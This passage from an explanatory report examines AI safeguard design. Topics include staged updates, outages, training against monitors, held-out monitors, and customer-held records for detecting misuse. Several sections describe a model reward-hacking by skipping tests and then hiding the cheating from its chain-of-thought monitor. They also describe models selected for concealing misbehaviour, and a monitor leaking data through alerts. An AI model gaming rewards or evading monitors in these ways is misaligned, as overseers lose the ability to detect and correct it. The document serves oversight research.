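AI developers can make the same kind of mistake by changing a classifier or a reviewer's instructions for all users at once. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed auto-review's instructions on July 9, 2026, and the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to private repositories as data theft. OpenAI restored the previous policy four days later because of "a prompting regression", according to release notes that Vaughan quotes.

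Staged updates are best at catching large mistakes. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and tries a new classifier on 1% of them. If the new version raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 5%, false flags in the test group rise from about 5 a day to 500, and the developer can stop the update before it reaches everyone else. A rise from 0.05% to 0.06% would add about one false flag a day, which could go unnoticed for weeks.

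Staging also delays urgent repairs. CrowdStrike designed its rules for rapid release because attackers change their methods quickly, and a developer fixing a newly discovered jailbreak has the same reason to hurry. The developer can shorten the stages but should still update only one layer at a time, so that another layer can catch what a faulty update lets through.

### When a shared service goes down

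Outages can also spread through services that several layers or products share. In one incident, a configuration change at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, so logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, Codex and the developer platform. OpenAI reported that another outage, on June 2, 2026, caused Codex to reject requests for about two hours. The error code it returned normally means a user has sent too many requests, so the outage would have looked like a rate limit to an honest user.

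Three days later, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), which reproduces the company's status updates, indicates that OpenAI restored access within about five hours of identifying the problem. The updates don't give the number of accounts or a cause, so the error may have been unrelated to safeguards.

Developers have to decide in advance whether a layer should block or allow requests when a service it needs is down. Suppose a classifier fails for an hour, and in that time users send a million requests, 100 of them harmful. The remaining layers catch 90 of the 100. Blocking everything would stop the other ten, but would also refuse 999,900 harmless requests. That clearly wouldn't be worth it if the ten were requests for insults, but it could be if answering one of them would help somebody build a biological weapon.

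Developers can often avoid both extremes. If the biology classifier fails, the service could send only biology questions to a weaker model. If a monitor that reads stored logs fails, the logs can wait until it recovers. If a layer receives a faulty update, it can keep using the last version that worked.

Blocking usually makes more sense for an agent's risky actions. Codex's reviewer, for example, denies an action if the review takes too long (Vaughan, 2026, *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*). A wrongful denial usually does little harm, because the agent can often recover from it.

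A layer that blocks requests during an outage should record the reason and keep those blocks out of the user's history. Otherwise, investigators who review any account with ten refusals in a day would have to review every busy user, and a rule that bans accounts after three flags would ban many of those users before anyone fixed the outage.

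## Should alerts be used to train models and other safeguards?

Safeguard layers can also affect each other through training, before a service handles any requests. A developer can penalise a model whenever a monitor flags it, to teach it to avoid alerts, or use one safeguard's alerts as training examples for another. Penalising the model is riskier because the model can reduce its alerts either by behaving better or by becoming harder to catch.

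### Training a model against its monitor

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this question. The experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. OpenAI was training a reasoning model on programming problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing tests. The model learned to get the reward by making programs quit before the tests ran or skip the tests.

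Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o as the monitor, though it was weaker than the model it monitored. It caught 60% of these cases when it read only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it also read the chain of thought, where the monitored model often wrote that it planned to cheat.

The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the model lost points when its reasoning revealed cheating. A little of this training helped. But after heavy training, the model still cheated often, its reasoning no longer mentioned the cheating, and the monitor caught very little.

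A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose passing the tests earns one point, an alert subtracts one, and the model can honestly solve 30% of a set of hard problems. Honest work then earns an average of 0.3 points per problem. Open cheating earns only 0.05 if the monitor catches 95% of it, so the penalty makes honest work score higher. But if the model cheats without writing about it and the monitor catches only 10%, cheating earns 0.9 points. Training reinforces whatever earns the most points, so the model can end up hiding its cheating without having planned to deceive anyone.

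The experiment is nearly two years old and covered a narrow kind of cheating. It is strong evidence that training against a monitor can ruin the monitor, but it doesn't show how much training that would take with a current model.

### Can newer models hide their reasoning?

OpenAI has also tested whether models can control what they write in their chains of thought. The models struggled to do so, even when told that a monitor was reading. Larger models had more control, but control decreased with longer reasoning and with more post-training (the training after a model's initial training on text). OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring yet.

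A later OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), is less reassuring. It reports that reinforcement learning, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over its reasoning. Models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Pachocki and his colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning.

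The two studies seem to disagree about whether further training makes it easier or harder for a model to control its reasoning. Both measured this ability, not the model's tendency to hide things. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked the model to hide its cheating, but the reward favoured hiding it. A model's failure to disguise its reasoning on request is therefore only weak evidence that it would remain easy to monitor after being trained against a monitor.

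### Reasoning that reached the graders by accident

Developers can train against a model's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), without meaning to. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that might act against their developers, describes an example in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. An error exposed the CoT to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the CoT in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training.

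Redwood Research argues that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is over 99.9%. For the smaller error, it would have been at most 1%. An automated test that changes only the reasoning in a sample and checks whether the reward changes would work better for rare errors.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping reasoning out of its rewards. OpenAI later disclosed that it had made the same mistake, which it found with a system it built to scan its past training runs. Some graders, the models that score the work of the model being trained, had been able to read that model's reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts.

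OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably did little damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no difference, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepts this. The reviewer estimates that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the mistake would otherwise raise about deploying these models. But the reviewer also describes how the training could have done harm without affecting OpenAI's measurements. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall (the review says 150, apparently a slip), and the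 grader lowered its reward only in those cases. The average scores would barely change, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal.

OpenAI ran other experiments in which rewards put pressure on a model's reasoning, and found that the reasoning changed little. All but one of these experiments had more affected samples than the training of any released model. The results are good evidence about the features OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but weaker evidence about rare admissions of bad motives, which might disappear after less training.

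The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the training suppressed such admissions. If it did, a monitor could probably still catch the model planning a damaging action. The bigger problem would be losing evidence about the model's motives, which its developer might need before deciding whether to train a more capable successor the same way.

### When one safeguard labels another's training data

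Training a classifier on alerts changes the safeguard but not the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy page (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 to update its classifiers regularly with data from incident response, bug bounties, red-teaming and monitors that run after a reply, and to retrain them rapidly against newly discovered attacks. ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), an entry in a database of company policies, calls the plan a requirement, but Anthropic introduced it as "non-binding".

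A developer who finds a missed attack can retrain the safeguard to catch it for every customer, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's classifier after Amazon's report. Developers can also use a slow monitor's verdicts to train a fast classifier to recognise attacks that the classifier missed.

A layer trained on another layer's alerts can learn that layer's mistakes. Suppose layer A checks 100 harmful requests and misses 10. If the developer uses A's verdicts to label layer B's training data, those 10 requests will be labeled harmless. If B learns the labels perfectly, it will miss the same 10, and the two layers together will miss 10% of harmful requests instead of the 1% expected if each missed 10% independently.

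Real training is rarely that exact. If A's 10 misses have nothing in common, B may learn from the 90 correct labels and flag most of the other 10. But if the missed requests all use the same disguise, B can learn to treat the disguise as a sign that a request is harmless. Suppose B passes 7 of the 10 requests that A missed and 3 of the 90 that A caught. B's miss rate is still 10%, but the joint miss rate is 7%.

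The developer won't notice this by testing B against A's verdicts. B will appear to miss only 3 of 90 harmful requests, or 3.3%. The 3 requests that A missed and B caught will count as false positives. If the developer retrains B to remove these supposed errors, B will no longer catch anything that A misses.

One precaution is to treat A's alerts as evidence of harm but not assume that requests A doesn't flag are harmless. The developer then needs another source of harmless examples, such as requests that people have reviewed. Reviewing unflagged requests at random would be a very expensive way to find the harmful ones A missed. If 100 requests in a million are harmful and A catches 90 of them, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged requests, on average, to find each miss.

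Bug bounties and red-teaming find missed attacks with much less effort than reviewing ordinary traffic, because testers look for attacks that get past the existing layers. The attacks they find are therefore better than a monitor's verdicts for training a classifier to catch what the other layers miss. But testers find only the attacks they think of, so a developer still needs to review some ordinary traffic.

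Models can inherit flaws in a similar way. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of earlier ones, and a new model could learn reasoning habits that make it hard to monitor. Redwood thinks this might matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. If so, a developer who fixed the grading error but kept training on the affected models' outputs could pass the damage on to new models.

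### How a held-out monitor works

A held-out monitor is one whose verdicts the developer never uses to train or select the model or the other safeguards. It can show whether a drop in alerts reflects better behaviour. Suppose a training monitor and a held-out monitor each flag 8% of a model's tasks. The developer then trains the model against the training monitor until that monitor flags only 1%. If the held-out monitor also flags about 1%, the model has probably improved. If it still flags 6%, the model has mostly learned to avoid being flagged by the training monitor.

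This comparison works only if the two monitors differ enough that a model that learns to evade the training monitor doesn't also evade the held-out one. For example, the training monitor could read the model's outputs while the held-out monitor reads its reasoning or activations.

Keeping a monitor's verdicts out of training doesn't fully protect it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding or penalising a model's outputs can also change its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher there, suspects that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidental exposure did, because the models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output. A developer should therefore keep testing a held-out monitor on known cases of misbehaviour. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI lists such tests, including recorded incidents and simulated attacks, among the ways it evaluates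 its internal monitors.

Held-out monitors also add computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring its research and training runs takes about 20% as much computing power as running the models. A second set of monitors of the same size would add about another 20%. A developer who only wanted to measure misbehaviour could run the second set on 5% of tasks, which would add about 1%. Out of a million tasks, that would still be 50,000 checks, enough to estimate an alert rate of 1% to within about 0.1 percentage points. But the held-out monitors could not then stop harm in the other 95%.

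The less obvious drawback is that the developer has to leave useful data unused. Every alert from a held-out monitor shows something the model does wrong, and the staff who see it will want to correct the behavior.

### Choosing a model by its alert rate

Even a developer who never trains on a monitor's verdicts can weaken the monitor by using its scores to choose between models. Consider three versions of a model:

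| Version | Tasks on which it cheats | Cheating that the monitor catches | Alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly cheats often | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Openly cheats less often | 5% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Cheats often but hides it | 10% | 40% | 4% |

Suppose one version of a model hides its cheating, while another cheats half as often but triggers more alerts. A developer who picks the version with the lowest alert rate will release the one that hides its cheating. Redwood Research warns that selecting against the reward hacking a developer has observed may favour models that cheat in ways the developer is less likely to notice.

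Selection puts much less pressure on a model than training does. Choosing one of 16 versions conveys at most four bits of information from the monitor, since four yes-or-no answers can identify any one of the 16. Reinforcement learning can use a separate verdict on each of millions of attempts. Selection can't create new behaviour, but if one of the versions already hides its misbehaviour, a single choice is enough to release that version. The pressure also grows each time a company repeats the choice with a new model.

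Chance also makes the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 20 versions would each trigger alerts on 5% of tasks in the long run, and the developer tests each on 1,000 tasks. The lowest of the 20 measured rates will be about 3.7% on average, roughly a quarter below the true rate. Testing the chosen version on new tasks would correct this error, but it wouldn't expose a model that consistently hides its cheating from that monitor.

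A held-out monitor is only useful if it influences some decisions. A reasonable rule is to let it stop a release or a training run, then have staff investigate the cause by other means. If staff instead make small changes and rerun the monitor until the alerts stop, they are selecting for a model that the monitor doesn't flag, and they need a new held-out monitor.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

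OpenAI adopted some related precautions in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says this documentation should cover training, containment and monitoring. Monitors should catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible, and training should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

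The guidelines also call for agents to find and repair faulty training environments, so that models can't earn rewards by cheating. Such repairs are a good way to use an alert without teaching the model to avoid the monitor. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, for example, the developer could have changed the tests to fail programs that quit early. The model would then get no reward for cheating, whether or not it mentioned the cheating in its reasoning.

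IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) also recommends that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, including when it generated training data or graded other models. They could then remove the effects of its outputs. If developers kept the same records for safeguards and found that a monitor missed a type of attack, they could identify every classifier trained on that monitor's verdicts.

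Other OpenAI policies come closer to training on alerts. In August 2026, OpenAI was improving its reward models, which score behaviour during training, to "better detect and discourage unsafe behavior". It also planned to use what it learned from evaluations and alignment research in both training and safeguards. Training with these reward models could weaken OpenAI's monitors if both rely on the same signs. OpenAI recognises this danger, since its October description of its internal monitors has a section on monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion".

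### The case for fixing known faults

Developers have a strong reason to train on known failures. If a monitor catches an agent deleting files without permission and the developer keeps that case out of training, the agent that reaches customers may still delete files. After its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI used the failures to build new evaluations, improve the model's alignment, and design a new monitor. If it had changed only the monitor, the model would have been just as likely to repeat them.

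Whether training on alerts is worth the damage to a monitor depends partly on whether the monitor can stop harm. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in 2% of tasks and a monitor blocks 90% of those attempts, so 0.2% of tasks end in harm. Training on the alerts cuts the attempts to 0.5% of tasks. If the monitor then blocks only half of them, 0.25% of tasks end in harm, slightly more than before. If it still blocks 70%, only 0.15% do. Training reduces harm in this example as long as the monitor still blocks more than 60% of attempts.

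If the monitor raises alerts only after the harm is done, the same training cuts harm from 2% of tasks to 0.5%, however much it weakens the monitor. The developer would still lose some ability to discover what was going wrong, which is serious if the remaining failures are the worst ones.

Developers can avoid some of this tradeoff by penalising the harmful action itself. A test that checks whether the files still exist gives the same result whatever the model writes in its reasoning. The model still has some incentive to find harmful actions the test doesn't cover, and the training may still change its reasoning, but leaving a plan out of its reasoning doesn't help it avoid the penalty. Some training on the reasoning itself may also be useful. For instance, a developer could reward understandable reasoning without penalising reasoning that reveals a plan to cheat.

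The argument for training on alerts is strongest when they concern an outside attacker. Retraining a classifier on a new jailbreak doesn't reward the model for hiding anything, and leaving the gap open would let anyone who knew the technique keep using it. Attackers will look for other gaps whether or not this one is closed. When the alert concerns the model's own behaviour, a developer should first fix the tests or permissions that made the behaviour possible, then train on what remains. The developer should also keep at least one different kind of monitor out of that training.

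## Who should hold the pooled records?

A monitor can't find a pattern in a month of requests unless somebody keeps them that long. Many banks, healthcare providers and law firms want their AI provider to keep nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to satisfy these customers in 2026, and their systems now differ mainly in who finds out when something looks wrong.

### How the dispute developed

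On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days. The rule applied even to customers with zero data retention, including those who used Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic says nothing changed for consumers or other businesses, whose data it already kept. OpenAI also keeps business customers' content for up to 30 days by default, so the dispute concerns only customers who had an exemption from data retention.

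CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that regulated companies could not adopt the models because letting Anthropic store their data would violate privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That may be too strong, since The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes such storage only as "awkward to sign off" under GDPR. Customers told Anthropic that if another company stored their data, they would have to notify their own clients and update contracts. Many also have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. They accepted that a person should review alerts but wanted one of their own staff to do it.

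On August 19, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without giving OpenAI's staff access to the content. A week earlier, Anthropic had called its retention rule "essential" in the risk report that Axios quoted. But on September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the records themselves. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications.

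Anthropic thus suspended an "essential" rule for some customers before its replacement was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that its real-time classifiers and enforcement still applied, and that Anthropic could withdraw the exemption. A well-known bank is also less likely than an unknown customer to attack someone. But a thief can steal a bank's access key, and stolen credentials were one of Anthropic's main reasons for keeping records.

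EFS entered public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the change on November 23. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft's service will follow. OpenAI planned to begin rolling out PSP and publish a technical white paper in September. Its developer documentation now lists PSP among its data controls and refers customers to an appendix of the white paper. The paper has therefore appeared, but the documentation doesn't give its date.

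### The three designs

The table compares Anthropic's original rule with the two newer systems. The EFS column applies when the customer has turned on all three EFS options: customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | EFS | PSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the content is | With Anthropic, or with Amazon or Google if the customer uses their services | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure or OpenAI's |
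| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer chooses to manage them | The customer | The customer |
| What analyses it | Anthropic's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on their services | OpenAI's automated systems |
| Over what window | 30 days | A "rolling window" of unstated length | Not stated in the announcement or documentation |
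| Who receives the alert | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full, OpenAI in part |
| What the provider's staff learn | The content of flagged conversations | No content; whether they learn of the alert is unclear | The alert's category and severity |
| Who reviews it | A small group of approved Anthropic staff | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who can act on it | Anthropic | The customer; Anthropic's role is unclear | OpenAI and the customer |

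PSP sends OpenAI a one-way signal much like the fixed-format messages between reactor divisions. The one exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for its staff to review under all its arrangements because US law requires it to report such material.

The missing window lengths matter because an attacker could hide by spacing requests out. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* makes this point and adds that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. In the earlier example, a plan is split into five requests, each 8 times as common among attackers as among other users. If the attacker sends one every eight days, a 30-day window contains at most four of them, and the estimated probability of an attack peaks at 29% instead of 77%. A seven-day window never contains more than one, so the estimate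 never rises above 0.08%.

OpenAI's own storage may have a larger gap. Its documentation indicates that when OpenAI stores the content, it may keep only flagged requests and a sample of the rest. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the sample. If it kept a random 10% and the classifiers flagged none of the five requests, it would hold all five for only one in 100,000 such plans, on average.

### When a thief uses a customer's key

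Suppose a thief steals a bank's access key and uses it overnight to look for weaknesses in other companies' networks. Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic can detect the change in behaviour and read the flagged conversations. Its reviewers may not know whether the bank hired someone to do this, but they can block the key while they ask.

In this case, the published documents are clearest about EFS. Its automated systems look for signs of stolen credentials and send the bank what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec explains that the Safety Case can feed into the software where the bank's security team already collects alerts. The team can then look up the original records, compare them with staff logins and cancel the key, probably faster than an outsider could.

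However, the bank now has to staff the alert queue, according to Help Net Security. If nobody is on duty, the thief may have until morning before anyone reads the alert. An intruder who has also broken into the bank's cloud account might delete the records and the Safety Case, so the bank should protect both with separate credentials and copy alerts elsewhere as they arrive.

With PSP, both the bank and OpenAI learn of the alert, and OpenAI could suspend the key even if nobody at the bank responds. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention stolen credentials. If the signal shows only a severe cybersecurity risk, OpenAI can't tell whether the bank is the attacker or the victim.

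### When the customer is the abuser

EFS is weakest when the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the alerts go to the people Anthropic would want to investigate. They could ignore an alert or treat it as a sign to change their methods. The most serious gap in the published design is that neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's article explains whether Anthropic also learns of the alert, or what happens if the customer does nothing.

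Anthropic has some protection against customers who are themselves the abusers. Its real-time classifiers still block individual requests, and it offers EFS only to eligible organisations, such as systemically important banks, which are unlikely to be running criminal operations. But Anthropic is also working to extend EFS to other companies' products, whose customers it may know less well. If a company like the one that ran thousands of fake dating personas had qualified for EFS, it would have received any alerts about its own fraud.

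PSP handles this case better because OpenAI can use the category and severity to decide whether to act against the customer. OpenAI can also put a customer under Safety Retention if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent a severe risk. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. But it promises to notify the customer in writing first, which gives an abuser time to stop or move to another service. Safety Retention also doesn't give OpenAI the earlier records, which may exist only on the abuser's computers.

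The 30-day rule is clearly the strongest option here. Under it, Anthropic can read flagged conversations without the customer's cooperation, keep them beyond the 30 days and ban the account. In the biology cases Anthropic investigated, the institution behind a grant application mattered as much as the science, and a category and severity rating alone would not have included that information.

### When a campaign spreads over several customers

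Attackers may run a campaign through several customers' accounts, either by stealing keys from each customer or by setting up several companies. Pogorelec cites an operation from Anthropic's September report that targeted roughly 50 organisations. In that operation, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

Suppose attackers split the five-request plan across five customers, with one request at each. A monitor examining each customer separately would estimate a 0.08% chance of an attack every time and raise no alert. OpenAI could compare the categories and severities it receives from different customers, but here it would receive none. It could ask the monitors to report weaker suspicions too, but it would then learn more about honest customers.

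Anthropic wants to correlate activity "across time and accounts", and OpenAI lists coordination across accounts among the risks PSP should catch. But one customer may have several accounts, and neither announcement explains whether a monitor may combine records from two companies that each hold their own keys.

When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company runs EFS and the data stays in its environment. A campaign that used both services would leave part of the evidence with each company. Anthropic's original rule left the records with these cloud companies too, so it didn't create a single store of every conversation with Claude.

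Providers can still link some accounts without reading content, as Anthropic did in its distillation cases. OpenAI's documentation classes account details, metadata and usage statistics as "system data", separate from customer content, so keeping prompts away from OpenAI's staff needn't prevent such linking. Linking should work well against attackers who reuse a payment card, but badly against those who steal API keys from unrelated companies.

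### When the alert is wrong

Suppose a drug company's researchers discuss a dangerous virus while developing a vaccine, and the monitor raises an alert. Under the 30-day rule, an Anthropic reviewer can read the conversation and clear it, but may not know about the project and may have no right to see the company's drug-safety records. Under EFS, the company's own staff decide. They have the best information, but also an incentive to dismiss inconvenient alerts.

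If EFS alerts don't lead Anthropic to restrict the account, a false alarm wastes only the company's staff time. But Pogorelec reports that the providers don't use the stored content to train models or classifiers, so the monitor could keep making the same error. Customers would have to send corrections some other way.

Under PSP, OpenAI may restrict the drug company based only on an alert's category and severity. The company can then appeal by sharing the conversation, but a law firm in the same position might be unable to share the privileged document that would clear it. The announcement explains how to appeal, but not how severe an alert must be before OpenAI acts, or whether the customer keeps its access during the appeal.

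Without the content, OpenAI will also struggle to measure how often its alerts are wrong. As with Anthropic's bans, counting successful appeals would give only a minimum, and some honest PSP customers can't share the evidence that would clear them. OpenAI could ask some PSP customers to share a random sample of alerts, or test the same monitor on ordinary customers' traffic, which it keeps, although a hospital's requests may differ a lot from that traffic.

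### What can go wrong with stored records

Customers who object to retention have good reasons. A thief who broke into a provider's central store could take a month of prompts from many companies, and a court could order the provider to hand records over. The developers of OpenPCC, a proposed standard for confidential AI services, argue on the Cloud Security Alliance website that the only way to guarantee nobody can steal or subpoena prompts is not to store them.

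Anthropic says its staff can't read stored conversations by default, and reviewers can't alter the log that records each time they open one. These measures limit misuse by employees, but they don't protect the records from a court order. Anthropic may also keep data beyond 30 days when the law requires it or when its systems have flagged the content.

Moving the records to customers changes these risks but doesn't remove them. If 100 customers each have a 1% chance of a breach every year, an average of one customer a year loses its records. If one central store with the same 1% risk held all the records, the average would be the same, but all 100 customers would lose their records together about once a century. A central store attracts more attackers, but its owner can afford better security than many customers can. A court can demand records from a customer too, but the customer at least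 knows about the demand and can contest it.

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says the disagreement is over evidence. In comments reported by the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS before the EFS announcement, he said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate cases itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. He also pointed out that customers who keep the records also have to investigate them.

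Who should hold the records depends on the customer. A bank with its own investigators and strict duties of confidentiality has a good claim to hold its own records, provided the AI company also learns the category and severity of each alert. A newly registered company that nobody has vetted has a much weaker claim, since it might be the only party able to read the evidence against it.

### What confidential computing could guarantee

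Customers who use PSP or EFS have to trust the provider's statement that its staff can't read their content. Encryption alone can't remove the need for that trust, because the monitor has to decrypt the records to analyse them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the data during analysis. It runs the program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer whose memory the hardware keeps encrypted. ksayid explains in notes on the technology that even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read the data inside.

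Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere check which program is running there. For a safeguard, it could work as follows:

1. The customer encrypts its records and keeps the key.
2. The provider loads the monitor into the protected environment.
3. The hardware produces a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the monitor's software.
4. The customer's system compares this fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved, and releases the key only if they match.
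5. The monitor decrypts the records inside the environment, analyses them and sends out an alert if it finds a problem.

If the hardware works as intended, the customer no longer has to take the provider's word that only the approved program handled the records. The provider couldn't secretly give employees access or substitute a program that copied every prompt.

A fixed alert format would also limit leaks. If each alert contained only one of 20 categories and one of three severities, it could convey at most about six bits of information. A malicious monitor that sent 1,000 alerts could then leak only about 740 bytes, or roughly 120 words, through their contents, though it might also encode something in their timing.

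Attestation can't show that the monitor is accurate or that its rules are fair. A fingerprint identifies the software but doesn't reveal what it does, so somebody the customer trusts has to inspect the code. A flaw in the hardware could also expose the data. A customer who controls the storage can give incomplete records to a monitor that works correctly. The provider could detect missing records by keeping a fingerprint of each encrypted exchange and having the monitor compare the two sets. But it couldn't force an abusive customer to produce records the customer had deleted.

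Updates would be a constant difficulty because every change to the monitor gives it a new fingerprint, which the customer has to approve. Anthropic can often adjust a classifier within ten days, so a bank that took a month to inspect each version would always be running an old one. If the bank approved everything the provider signed, attestation would protect it little better than SolarWinds' genuine signature protected Orion's users. An independent auditor who inspected each version for many customers could shorten the delay, but those customers would then all depend on the same auditor.

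Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that these technologies can give stronger guarantees than policies alone. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved challenges. Neither company's announcement mentions confidential computing, so "no staff access" may not mean that the hardware prevents access.

The technology could also help detect campaigns that span several companies. Customers could release their keys to one attested monitor, which would compare their records without showing them to the provider or to each other. Each customer would have to agree, and the monitor would become a very attractive target for attackers, but it could recognise a plan split into five requests that no customer could detect alone.

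Complete anonymity would prevent a provider from establishing that five requests came from the same customer. OpenPCC aims to hide both the content of requests and the customer's identity, including clues from payments, timing and metadata. Anthropic used these clues to connect the distillation accounts.
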